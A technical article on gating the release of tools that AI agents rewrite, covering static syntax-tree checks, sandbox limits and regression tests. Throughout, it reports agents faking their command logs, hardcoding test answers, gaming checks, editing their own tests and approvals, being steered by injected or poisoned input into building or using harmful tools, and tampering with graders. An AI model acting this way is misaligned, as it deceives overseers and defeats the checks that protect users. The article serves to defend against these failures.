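# Guarded release of self-modified tools: static checks, sandboxed execution and no-regression test gates

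## How an agent comes to rewrite its tools, and what a release gate does

Guarded release is a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent may start using a tool whose code the agent has rewritten. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with code that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. A tool is a piece of that code with a fixed interface, which the agent calls to, for example, open a file or run a command. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "harness" for the whole software layer around the model, including the tools, the memory, the permission limits and the loop itself. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), frontier coding agents now write parts of their own harness.

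An invented tool, parse_amount, reads text and returns the amount of money mentioned in it as a number. It has ten tests, each pairing a text with the correct answer. The version now in use, called the incumbent, passes the first eight.

| Test | Text | Correct answer | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | £5 | 5 | passes |
| T2 | £12.50 | 12.5 | passes |
| T3 | £1,234,567.89 | 1234567.89 | passes |
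| T4 | Total due: £99.99 | 99.99 | passes |
| T5 | GBP 40 | 40 | passes |
| T6 | -£15.00 | -15 | passes |
| T7 | no charge | no amount | passes |
| T8 | £1,200 | 1200 | passes |
| T9 | 1.234,56 € | 1234.56 | fails |
| T10 | (£250.00) | -250 | fails |

T9 uses a comma as the decimal mark, in the continental style, and T10 puts a negative sum in brackets, as accountants do. An agent that repeatedly fails on continental invoices may open the source of parse_amount and write a new version, called the candidate. If the candidate treats brackets as a minus sign and the last comma or full stop in a number as the decimal mark, T9 and T10 now pass, but £1,200 is parsed as 1.2.

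A bad tool rewrite does more damage than a bad answer. If an agent misreads one invoice, the mistake is confined to that task, and whoever checks the task can catch it. But a faulty parse_amount misreads every sum like £1,200 in every later task, and the agent uses the result without checking it because the tool is meant to save that work. The error may not show up until weeks after the rewrite, in a budget or a payment.

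### From self-editing agents to release practice

The idea of a machine that rewrites its own code predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2007, would accept a rewrite only with a formal proof that it helps. Nobody can supply such proofs for a working AI system, and two projects from 2025 used benchmark scores instead.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave an agent tools for opening files, overwriting them and running shell commands, and had it improve its own code. After each round they tested the new version on benchmarks, and the best version so far wrote the next one. They ranked versions by a weighted sum of benchmark score (half), low cost (a quarter) and speed (a quarter). In this sum, five points of benchmark accuracy count as much as saving one dollar per problem.

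Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the agent went from solving 17% of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified (a collection of real software bugs) to solving 53%. Several of the changes it made were tool rewrites. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files. It soon wrote itself an editor that changes only the relevant lines, and in round 9 it added a tool that finds where a piece of code defines a name. The score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. With only 50 problems, some of this variation is chance, but an automatic update to version 13 would probably have given users a worse agent.

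The other project, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started from an agent with two tools, a shell and an editor that could only show or replace entire files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The offspring enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0%, and 30.7% of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, up from 14.2%. One change was a better edit tool, which can show a range of lines and replace a chosen string.

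Such lenient admission makes sense for a search. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a rule rejecting every version that did worse than its parent would have ended that line early. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without the archive, always building on the latest version, a single poor self-edit made later gains harder. Bad versions can therefore be worth keeping to build on, but they are not worth deploying, and neither project was trying to decide which versions to deploy.

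Later authors took a long-established routine for that decision from software engineering. *AgentDevel* (2026) treats self-improvement as release engineering. The agent has one official version, and each round produces exactly one release candidate, which either becomes the next official version or is discarded. The two versions are compared example by example, with a pass that turns into a fail counted as a regression and a fail that turns into a pass counted as a fix. This shows losses that an average score could miss. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that an agent release can cover prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies, and that each needs a recorded version so that developers can control changes or roll them back.

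### The gate, step by step

Applied to a single tool, the routine has five steps.

1. The agent proposes. It writes the candidate and hands it over, and the incumbent stays in use meanwhile.
2. A static policy check reads the candidate's code against written rules without running it. One rule might forbid parse_amount to import any networking library, since reading a number needs none.
3. A sandbox runs the candidate. This is an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, write, reach and consume.
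4. A test suite, run inside the sandbox, compares the candidate with the incumbent. Under the no-regression rule, the candidate must pass every test that the incumbent passes and at least one more.
5. A separate controller releases the candidate in place of the incumbent, or discards it.

Steps 2 to 4 are guards, which are checks outside the agent's control, and any one of them can reject the candidate. The rewrite with the decimal-mark rule passes the static check, because it contains nothing forbidden, and runs harmlessly in the sandbox. It fixes T9 and T10 but fails T8, so the controller discards it.

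This order is partly for safety, since a check that reads code is most useful before the code has run, and partly to save money. Reading a file of code takes a moment, while each round of Robeyns and colleagues' run cost roughly 470 dollars for writing and benchmarking combined. Zhang and colleagues even split their benchmark into stages to save money. Every new agent first tried 10 tasks, which showed whether it could still edit code at all. Those that passed went on to 60, and only an agent that solved over 40% of those and ranked among the top two in the archive got the full 200. For a tool like parse_amount, whose ten tests finish almost at once, the savings hardly matter, and the reason for the order is safety.

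Because the checks that take little compute run first, a harmless candidate that the static check refuses never reaches the tests, and nobody learns whether it would have been an improvement.

### Why the proposer must not run the tests or make the release

The gate is useful only if the agent can't operate it. Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) divides the work among three owners. The agent owns the proposed change. A sandbox controller owns the environment and decides when a run starts. A release controller owns the version in use and changes it only after the sandbox returns an acceptable result. If the agent controlled any two of these, it could easily bypass the gate by writing "passed" into a status field, leaving out failed checks, or reporting only the better of two runs.

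*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) states the same principle as an invariant. An agent may base a proposal on the last system state it saw, but only an authoritative service can apply it, and only if everything the proposal depends on is still current. If the agent wrote a candidate using Monday's version of `parse_amount` and a colleague replaced that version on Tuesday, the gate has to check the candidate on Wednesday against the system as it is then.

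The best measurement of how much separation helps in practice comes from an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) that Jarmak reports. They held the agent and its tools fixed and varied what the evaluator could observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but measurement showed that 56% of the changes did nothing or made things worse. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted all 54, and the best state reached along the way eroded by 19%. The same judge's error disappeared on a task where success was plain from the finished product, which suggests that the error came from limits on what the judge could observe. Jarmak considers this strong evidence within its testbed but acknowledges that the evidence for execution gates in general is thin, and the three-way split rests mostly on argument.

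Evidence that some agents falsify their own records gives the argument some support. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites an independent investigation of agents under evaluation, which had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones actually executed. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it on a small scale. Even this small share means that an agent's own log cannot be accepted as proof that a test passed.

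Builders of recent systems have drawn the line in different places:

- *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent whose proposers and scorers each run in a fresh sandbox. The scoring code and the hidden data never enter the proposer's sandbox, and the scorer ignores what the agent reports about its own runs.
- In *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that develops its own core code, the subordinate workers write in isolated copies and cannot commit anything to the live system.
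- *Loop Engineering* (2026) has five roles: a planner, a builder, a guardian who reviews, a test controller and a release controller.

These safeguards are meant to prevent a drift that no single step reveals. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test so that incomplete output passes, then grants a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Each edit could be logged as "self-improvement". The first is possible only if the agent can edit its own tests, and the third only if it controls its own approvals.

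### A working gate: Parthenon Law

Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, built a similar gate for a system that drafts legal documents. The system runs a commercial coding agent inside a harness of tools, written procedures and reference data. One model role, the solver, writes a draft, and an evaluator grades it against criteria that the solver is never shown. A learner then receives an account of what went wrong, with names, dates, amounts and the wording of the criteria removed, and proposes edits to the harness. It may add at most one tool file per step, which must be in plain Python and under a size limit.

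The system accepts an edit only if the feedback behind it is general enough to act on, any tool code compiles and passes static safety checks, and the edited harness has a higher pass rate than the last accepted one. If the pass rate does not improve, the system reinstates the old harness and logs the rejected candidate.

Geng and Liu tried the loop on ten hard tasks with a total of 545 criteria, starting from an empty harness and running for ten steps. With OpenAI's Codex agent on the small GPT-5.4-mini model, accuracy under the gate rose from 45.3% to 55.8%. A second run with Anthropic's Claude Code on Haiku 4.5 ended within 0.4 points of that. Geng and Liu were testing their own system, and some of the accepted gains may have been luck. The scores of ungated candidates swung by several points from one step to the next, and a gate that keeps only new records will show a rising score whatever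 causes those swings.

The third condition is weaker than the no-regression rule because it compares pass rates, while the rule compares the sets of tests passed. The faulty parse_amount candidate passes nine tests of ten and the incumbent passes eight, so the candidate wins on pass rate, 90% to 80%, and £1,200 becomes 1.2 in production. The no-regression rule rejects the candidate because it fails T8, which the incumbent passes. Geng and Liu do not say whether the rate must rise on each task or over all ten together, but on either reading two new passes can offset one loss. This seems inconsistent with their own standard for finished work, under which a memo that misses a material deadline is incomplete however good the rest is.

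A strict rule would probably have stalled the loop. Models both write and grade these drafts, so a few of the 545 criteria are likely to get different results in two runs of the same harness. The strict rule has little downside for fixed code like parse_amount, which gives the same answer every time.

### Where bad candidates come from

The most ordinary source is plain error, where the agent fixes what it meant to fix but breaks something else. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that replays past cases before it lets an agent make a lasting change to its own behaviour. Of the 383 changes the system rejected because of these replays, 211 (55%) had improved on the failure that prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. A gate that checked only the target failure would have let in all 211. Each round replayed at most two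 protected cases, so the true share of harmful fixes could well be higher.

A second source is optimisation towards the score. An agent under pressure to pass T9 and T10 can write a parse_amount that recognises those two texts and returns the stored answers. The candidate then passes all ten tests and satisfies the no-regression rule, but it reads continental invoices no better than before. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as the score rewards it and the agent can see the tests. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent ended up gaming a check. In *Infinity Machine*, the weakness was in the human operator's verifiers, two of which remained exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. That system now holds back any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain until someone has reviewed it.

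The remaining source is hostile influence on the agent. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages and the results of other tools, comes from strangers, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that this text can steer the agent. A parse_amount written under that influence might read all ten sums correctly and also copy every invoice to an outside address. It would do better on the tests than the non-malicious candidate that broke T8, so only the static check or the sandbox could stop it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested whether poisoned benchmarks could lead self-modifying coding agents to build a harmful tool. Of the pairings of system and model it tried, one both created such a tool and then used it.

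A gate cannot determine which of these sources produced a candidate, so the term "adversarial proposal" covers any candidate that would do harm, or pass the gate without being a real improvement, whether or not anyone intended it.

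## Static policy checks: reading the code before it runs

Each candidate first goes through the static policy check. Besides banning networking libraries, the rules for parse_amount might require a function with that name that takes a single text argument. The check can verify both rules from the code alone, and it gives the same result every time.

### From source code to verdict

The check starts by parsing the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. In the line `amount = float(text)`, the top node is an assignment. It contains the name `amount` and a function call, which contains the function's name, `float`, and its argument, `text`. Python's standard library includes a parser that builds this tree without running the code.

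The check then walks the tree, visiting every node, and compares three kinds of node with the policy. An import brings in an outside module, a call runs a function, and an attribute is a name after a dot, such as `system` in `os.system`. With the rules on the change itself added, the whole procedure is short:

```
check(candidate, incumbent, policy):
    if candidate changes a file outside policy.editable_files:
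        return "refused: file out of scope"
    if candidate.permissions is not a subset of incumbent.permissions:
        return "refused: new permission"

    tree = parse(candidate.code)
    if parsing failed:
        return "refused: not valid Python"

    for node in walk(tree):
        if node imports a module not in policy.allowed_modules:
            return "refused: import of " + module name
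        if node calls a function in policy.banned_calls:
            return "refused: call to " + function name
        if node uses an attribute in policy.banned_attributes:
            return "refused: use of " + attribute name

    if signature(tree) differs from incumbent.signature:
        return "refused: interface changed"
    return "accepted"
```

Code that does not parse gets a refusal, since the check cannot clear what it cannot read.

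When the check refuses a candidate, it reports which rule was broken, so the agent can repair a candidate that failed on a detail. The prompt-rewriting system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) sends the exact reason back to the model that drafted the change and allows up to three attempts. The system in *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) instead logs the refusal and moves on to the next proposal. This is simpler, but it can discard a good idea because of one forbidden function call.

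### Matching text and matching the tree

A cruder check searches the code for dangerous strings without parsing it into a syntax tree. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) uses one for a customer-support agent that could write its own tools, scanning for strings such as "sudo", "chmod", "curl", "wget" and "eval(" before a tool runs.

A plain text search can reject harmless code because it ignores the role of the matched text in the program. If a candidate for `parse_amount` contains the comment "strip curly quotes", the search rejects it because "curly" contains "curl", the name of a program that fetches web pages. A function named `retrieval` fails too, because `retrieval(` ends in `eval(`.

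Checking the syntax tree avoids both mistakes, because the tree leaves out comments and keeps each name whole. It also separates names that look alike. Python's built-in `compile` turns text into runnable code, while `re.compile` only prepares a search pattern, which a function that picks numbers out of text may well need. A text search for `compile(` rejects both, but a tree check can reject only the built-in.

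Text searches also miss any wording that their writers didn't foresee. Wahi concedes this about a scan for phrases that tell a model to read files or run commands, and keeps the phrase list private because a complete list would show what the scan overlooks. Code is easier to check than prose because differences in layout disappear when the parser builds the tree, but the check still covers only the names in its policy.

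For production use, Costa recommends replacing the string scan with a syntax-tree check and a list of permitted modules. The advice is sensible, but Costa did not test it. The system Costa built and measured had only the string scan.

### Lists of what is forbidden and lists of what is allowed

A deny-list lets code use anything that isn't on the list, while an allow-list lets it use only what is. A module that the policy's author never considered therefore gets past a deny-list but not an allow-list. As new libraries appear, a deny-list gets weaker unless somebody maintains it, whereas an unmaintained allow-list is only inconvenient, because it blocks the new libraries.

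AST-GUARD, the static check in Mukherjee and Tanjim's system, uses both. In that system a coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly rewrites the Python harness around a model, aiming for accurate and safe answers at a low cost in tokens. AST-GUARD reads each new harness before it runs and applies four groups of rules:

| Group | Examples | Why the rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden imports | os, subprocess, socket, requests, ctypes, pathlib | They give access to the operating system, other programs, the network or files |
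| Forbidden calls | exec, eval, compile, open, getattr, globals | They run text as code, open files, or look up names while the program runs |
| Forbidden attributes | system, popen, rmtree, urlopen | They start commands, delete folders or fetch web pages |
| Required structure | a class named Harness with the methods `__init__` and `run` | The rest of the system calls the harness through them |

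The rules vary by domain, the kind of task the harness performs. Coding and database queries get the "strict" level, with a short allow-list of imports. Text classification, multiple-choice questions, fact checking and picking out names get the "light" level, which keeps the standard forbidden imports but has a long allow-list. Mathematics gets the "minimal" level, which permits eval and compile because the harness may need to work out an expression such as "3*(4+5)". Because eval runs text as code, the check covers less of what may eventually run, and more depends on the sandbox.

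For a narrow tool, an allow-list is the better default. A policy for `parse_amount` could permit one module, `re`, which searches text for patterns, and would rarely need changing. Function calls are harder to list in advance because a candidate may define helper functions with any name. A practical policy can therefore combine an allow-list for modules with a deny-list for dangerous built-in functions. Costa recommends this combination for production, permitting modules such as `math` and `json` and blocking `eval` and `exec`.

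Mukherjee and Tanjim report a perfect structural safety score of 1.00 for their system on all 17 domains. The score averages six checks on the code, and AST-GUARD rejects candidates that break the same kinds of rule, so the system's design guarantees the result, as they acknowledge. The score is evidence that the filter worked, but it doesn't show that the harnesses were safe.

The comparison system, which rewrote harnesses for accuracy alone and without this guard, averaged 0.62 on the seven domains where it ran a search. About three-quarters of the shortfall came from two domains in which every candidate was malformed Python, so much of the code the static check removed in this setting was probably broken rather than dangerous.

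Little can be learned about AST-GUARD from the paper's overall rejection rate either. About 30 of every 100 proposals passed all the early gates, but those gates also included a trial run, a scored evaluation and a minimum score.

### Rules on the change itself

The rules so far apply to the candidate's code on its own. Other rules compare it with the incumbent and catch changes that would look harmless in isolation.

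An edit-scope rule limits which files a candidate may touch. The gate lists every file that differs between the two versions and rejects the candidate if any is outside that scope. For parse_amount, the agent may change only the file that holds the function, so it can't edit the tests, the policy or the gate's own settings.

Scope rules can also limit the size of a change. Geng and Liu limit each step to one tool file, and Wahi's system rejects any patch with more than two edits to a prompt's instructions, or more than five when a larger restructuring is needed. Small changes make it easier to trace a later failure to its cause. Mukherjee and Tanjim also want one structural change per round, but they put this in the agent's instructions, so no gate enforces it.

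An interface rule requires the function's name and parameters to stay the same. If a candidate for parse_amount requires a currency as a second argument, every existing call to the function breaks, even if the new code reads invoices well. Wahi reports a similar failure with a prompt. A rewrite changed the requested output from a single record to a list, and the scoring program crashed when the model returned correct answers in the new format. The system now applies each patch provisionally and checks that the declared output format has not changed.

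In Python, a static check can confirm that the function exists and takes one argument, but it often cannot determine what the function will return. To partly address this, Mukherjee and Tanjim follow AST-GUARD with a quick trial that loads the harness, connects it to a fake model with canned replies and runs three dummy examples. They report that this catches about 90% of malformed candidates in under a second.

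A permission rule concerns what the tool may do once it is in use, such as read a certain folder or contact a certain address. If every version comes with a list of the permissions it needs, the rule is a comparison of two sets:

permissions(candidate) ⊆ permissions(incumbent)

A candidate may request only permissions the incumbent already has. parse_amount reads a number from text, which requires no permissions, so the incumbent's set is empty and the gate rejects any candidate that requests any. The permission list is only a declaration, so the sandbox has to enforce it.

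Under the subset rule, each version's permissions lie within those of the version before, so after a hundred releases they still lie within what a person granted to the first. This prevents an agent from widening its access through small steps that each look reasonable. A new tool has no previous version to compare against, so the gate needs a separate upper limit for new tools.

The rule also blocks legitimate changes that need new permissions. A version of parse_amount that converted euros to pounds at today's rate would need network access, so the gate would reject it even if every user wanted the feature. Someone with the authority to grant that access would then have to decide whether to allow it. The same applies when one release drops a permission and a later one needs it, unless the gate compares candidates with a fixed limit instead of the latest version.

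### Flaws that no list of names covers

A candidate can satisfy all these rules and still use permitted functions unsafely. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, measured how often this happens in tools that language models write. Their system generates small Python functions that check whether another agent's planned action looks risky. A language model then audits each function for ten kinds of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, including missing authentication, unencrypted storage of sensitive data and openings for an outsider to inject commands.

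When DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o wrote the tools, the auditing model found such a weakness in over 20% of the initial versions on average. For GPT-4o on smart-device tasks, the share was 50%. The prompt had told the models to avoid all ten weaknesses. In one case, a user wanted to share genetic data with a doctor, and the tool meant to protect the data wrote sensitive information to a log file.

Since a model made these judgements, Yang and colleagues had four security researchers inspect 360 tools without seeing its verdicts. The researchers found 86 vulnerable tools (24%), close to the model's count of 89, so the rate does not seem to be an artifact of the auditing model. But the model had passed 12 of the 86, about one in seven. The system then tries to repair flawed tools in up to three rounds. In a second sample of 360 tools, taken after repair, the researchers still found 26 vulnerable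 ones.

These were new tools, so the rate for rewrites of a working tool could be very different. A rewrite of parse_amount, for example, has few ways to leak a password or skip a login. Checking for forbidden names would catch few of the ten weaknesses. Writing to a log is normal, for instance, and is a weakness only when the code writes something it shouldn't. A reviewer that can identify the code's purpose helps catch such problems, and in an automated loop that reviewer is usually another language model.

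### Why a mechanical refusal is final

Once a gate has both a mechanical check and a model reviewer, they will sometimes disagree. Wahi's rule is that a mechanical refusal stands whatever the reviewer thinks. Let M(p) be 1 if a proposed patch p passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and let T(p) be the same for the reviewer's approval. The system applies the patch only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1.

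The reviewer can therefore reject a patch but cannot overturn a rejection by the mechanical checks. In practice, it sees only patches that have passed those checks. After applying a patch, the system measures the pass rate again and undoes the change if the rate has fallen.

The first reason for this rule is that model reviewers can misjudge code badly. Wahi compared a model's ratings of software with those of human experts. One service never released the memory it used, which would crash it under sustained load. The model rated its robustness 4 out of 5, and the expert rated it 1. Another library contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The model rated that one 4 as well, and its review praised the error handling as defensive. The model had detected the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look harder would not have helped.

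Four rounds of rewriting the model's instructions, including adding specific penalties for memory leaks, never raised its exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Requiring the model to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. The reference scores are imperfect because 39 of the 54 came from another model tuned on human ratings.

A reviewer in a loop also faces text written to win its approval. In Wahi's system, the model that drafts patches keeps the reviewer's objections from one attempt to the next. A patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or, as Wahi admits, it may only be better tailored to the reviewer. Explanations in comments can't sway a rule about imports, because they don't change whether the code imports socket.

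Wahi's log of about 50 rounds records 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, a patch passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer approved it, but the pass rate the system then measured was lower, in one case falling from 88.9% to 33.3%, so the reviewer's approval was weak evidence that a change worked.

Five of the other events were refusals by the mechanical checks. Three patches contained instructions for the target model to read files or run commands, which the check was meant to catch. The other two contained too many examples, but the system was at fault because its written guidance allowed three examples per patch while the check allowed only one. The log should be read with some caution because it attributes one catch to the gates that, according to another part of the paper, only a human audit made.

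The best argument against making refusals final is that the reviewer might have overturned those two mistaken ones, but a reviewer with that power could also overturn correct refusals. It is safer for a person to correct the rule outside the loop, so that the correction applies to every later candidate. It also helps to generate the agent's instructions and the check's limits from the same file, so that they always match.

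This evidence is about prompts and comes from one author's field report, with no comparison run in which the reviewer could overrule the checks. The argument seems stronger for code, because checking whether a program contains a certain import requires no interpretation, while deciding whether a sentence tells a model to read a file sometimes does.

### What reading the code cannot settle

A rule against harm itself would be better than a list of forbidden names associated with harm, but it is mathematically impossible for any program to enforce such a rule perfectly.

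No checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would ever contact the network. Given any program Q that does not use the network, one can write a new program that runs Q and then contacts the network. The new program contacts the network if and only if Q finishes, so a checker that was right about every program would also reveal whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

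Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that no procedure can decide from the code of every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no static check can decide for every program whether it returns the right amount for every invoice. A static check can always decide whether the code contains an import of socket, because that depends only on the program's text and can be settled by walking the syntax tree.

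A static policy replaces the question that matters with a similar one that a program can answer. The two questions come apart in some cases, so the check will accept some harmful code, refuse some good code, or both. With a policy for parse_amount that permits only the module `re`, both errors are easy to produce:

| Candidate | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Imports a networking library and copies invoices to an outside address | refused | yes |
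| Reads British and continental amounts correctly, using only `re` | accepted | yes |
| Treats the last comma as a decimal mark, so £1,200 becomes 1.2 | accepted | no, it misses a harm |
| Reads both styles correctly and imports `decimal` to keep pennies exact | refused | no, it refuses good code |

The refusal of `decimal` is easy to fix. The module does exact decimal arithmetic, which suits money, and someone can add it to the list after checking what it does. Changing the list can't fix the comma error, because the faulty candidate uses the same text operations as the correct one, and any list of names that refused it would refuse the correct one too. Only running the code on a text like £1,200 reveals the difference.

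Mukherjee and Tanjim's results also show that tidy code does not guarantee good behaviour. They measured whether their harnesses led a model to refuse requests that were dangerous for a particular user, such as buying spirits for someone with hepatitis, while still helping with harmless ones. The full system scored 0.781 out of 1, and a version without the safety instructions for each domain scored 0.716. Both had a perfect 1.00 on the structural checks, which could not detect the difference.

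In the same paper, GPT-5.4 replaced the usual proposing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three domains. Its code used getattr, a common Python function on the forbidden list, and AST-GUARD rejected its work in mathematics and coding. The system fell back on its starting harness and scored about zero in both. In the third domain, GPT-5.4 scored 0.709 against Sonnet's 0.530, so it was evidently capable of the task. Mukherjee and Tanjim do not say whether the rejected code was harmless, but getattr has many harmless uses.

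How strict the check should be depends on the tool. The parse_amount tool needs almost nothing from outside, so a short allow-list will seldom block anything useful. A tool that fetches web pages needs network access, and checking names doesn't distinguish proper requests from improper ones. Users lose an improvement when the check wrongly rejects a candidate. The check may also wrongly accept a faulty candidate, so the first run takes place in a sandbox.

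## Isolated execution: running the candidate where it can do no harm

A sandbox limits what any code inside it can do, so the gate doesn't have to predict the candidate's behavior. For example, a program can't contact the network from a computer that has no connection, even if a static check missed the code that tries to.

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

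### What to limit

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries for Claude Code, one around files and one around the network. A release gate needs a few more, because a candidate can also do damage by never finishing or by using up the machine. These settings would suit `parse_amount`:

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Network | no connections | Sending invoices to an outside address, or downloading code that the static check never read |
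| Files | read the candidate and Python's own libraries, write only to a temporary folder | Changing the tests, the gate or the incumbent |
| Credentials | none present | Theft of passwords and access keys |
| Processes | at most four, all stopped at the end | Background programs that outlive the test |
| Time | two seconds per test | An endless loop that blocks the gate |
| Memory | 256 MB | Slowing or crashing other work on the machine |
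| Output size | 10 kB per test | Filling the disk or burying the log |

Limits on files, credentials and the network each provide protection if another fails. A candidate can't steal an access key that isn't in the sandbox, and without a network it can't send anything out. InfoQ (2026) reports a controlled test in which a phishing message led an employee to tell Claude Code to fetch cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking who gave the instruction would not have caught this, because it came from a legitimate user. Limits on files and outgoing connections could have stopped it.

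Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. The gate doesn't need to determine this for a slow candidate, because it times out after two seconds.

The process limit is easy to forget, because a test can end while programs it started keep running. In *SaltBench*, Hickey (2026) measured what different working methods cost coding agents and found 24 programs from a single run that were still active more than three hours after it ended. Of the 16 runs with a recorded cost in that batch, 11 overlapped with these leftover programs, though Hickey doesn't know whether they affected the costs. In a release gate, leftover programs could slow the machine enough that a good candidate times out.

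Limits can also be too tight. In *Infinity Machine*, a fixed memory limit of 2 GB stopped a valid physics calculation, and the system now sets the limit separately for each task. Running the incumbent under the same limits helps reveal this problem, since a limit that stops code known to work is clearly wrong. The log should also distinguish "out of memory" from "wrong answer". Hickey records runs that exceed their budget separately from wrong answers, and in one set of results all three of the over-budget runs had produced code that passed every test.

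### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections.

| | Restricted process | Container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | An ordinary program that the kernel bars from most actions | A group of programs with their own view of files, processes and network | A small virtual machine with its own kernel |
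| What it shares with the host | The kernel, and any files the policy leaves open | The kernel | The hardware, and the program that runs the virtual machine |
| What an escape requires | A gap in the policy or a flaw in the kernel | A configuration mistake or a flaw in the kernel | A flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine |

A flaw in a shared kernel can expose everything on the machine. Large cloud services run customers' code in microVMs partly for this reason, according to *Aquifer* (2026). *Tide* (2026) reports that platforms hosting AI agents now prefer microVMs too, since one server may run agents for many customers. gVisor is a middle option that intercepts and filters a container's requests to the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to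 40% overhead to sequential file reads.

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers, but argues that whether they also isolate better than a well-enforced process policy depends on which attacks one expects. The sandbox's contents matter too. A microVM with the company's access keys and an open network connection puts those keys at more risk than a restricted process that has neither.

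Stronger isolation takes more time and memory. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a Python call lasting 50 milliseconds, and aims to start a restricted process in under 10 milliseconds. Firecracker, a widely used microVM, takes about 125 milliseconds to boot and adds about 3 MB of memory, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026). The 3 MB excludes memory used by the system inside the microVM, which can be a lot. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train its agents run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per server. Memory probably explains part of the gap, because a microVM tends not to release memory it has stopped using.

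A fourfold difference hardly matters to a release gate, though it does to a company with thousands of sandboxes open at once. Giving each of `parse_amount`'s ten tests its own Firecracker microVM would add about 1.25 seconds of booting (10 × 125 milliseconds), so the gate may as well use the stronger isolation. For the tool's everyday calls, a restricted process may be the better choice, because an extra 125 milliseconds on each call would soon add up.

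### One run from start to finish

With the limits in place, a run of the candidate goes like this:

1. The controller creates a fresh sandbox from a fixed image, which is a saved copy of a file system, and copies in the candidate's file and nothing else from the agent's workspace.
2. It loads the candidate inside the sandbox and checks that `parse_amount` exists and accepts a single text.
3. It sends in the text of one test, such as "£1,200", and waits for a number to come back.
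4. Outside the sandbox, it compares that number with the correct answer and records the result.
5. After the last test, it stops every process and deletes the sandbox.

The incumbent goes through the same steps with the same image and limits. The correct answers never enter the sandbox, so the candidate can't read them there. It can't record its own result either. If it prints "passed" instead of the expected 1200, the controller marks the answer wrong.

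A sandbox has to be separate as well as new. Two jobs in *Infinity Machine* started in the same second and shared a working folder. The developer cancelled both and added a random suffix to the folder names.

The load check in step 2 belongs inside the sandbox because loading the candidate's Python file executes every statement outside a function. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agent revises its tools and other components during a task. A separate, isolated Python interpreter first checks that a new version loads, that the system can construct the component, and that its inputs have the declared form. The system then archives the exact file under a version number and refuses any other file submitted under that number, so a later test result always refers to known code.

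But AgentEvolver may put the new version into use before anyone has tested what it does. The agent that wrote the version also judges it, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Using a tool before testing it lets an agent try it out quickly during a task, but a release gate should test first. The `parse_amount` candidate that reads £1,200 as 1.2 loads without error, so it would misread invoices until later tests revealed the problem.

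The controller also needs to confirm that it is testing the code it received. In one AgentEvolver project, the agent revised the instructions of a helper agent, but the running helper showed no sign of the change. Testing that helper would have meant testing the old instructions under a new version number. The system went back to the earlier version, and the agent tried again.

### Why the agent's own workspace is the wrong place to test

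An agent may spend an hour writing a candidate, and by then its workspace is full of downloaded libraries, altered settings and half-finished files. A test run in that workspace measures the candidate together with everything around it, but only the candidate goes into production.

The best evidence on this comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a 642-task revision of a benchmark in which agents fix or extend real software projects. The original version ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. The grader first restored the test files but not other programs on the system, so a script could get full marks by tampering with one of those programs, without changing any source code.

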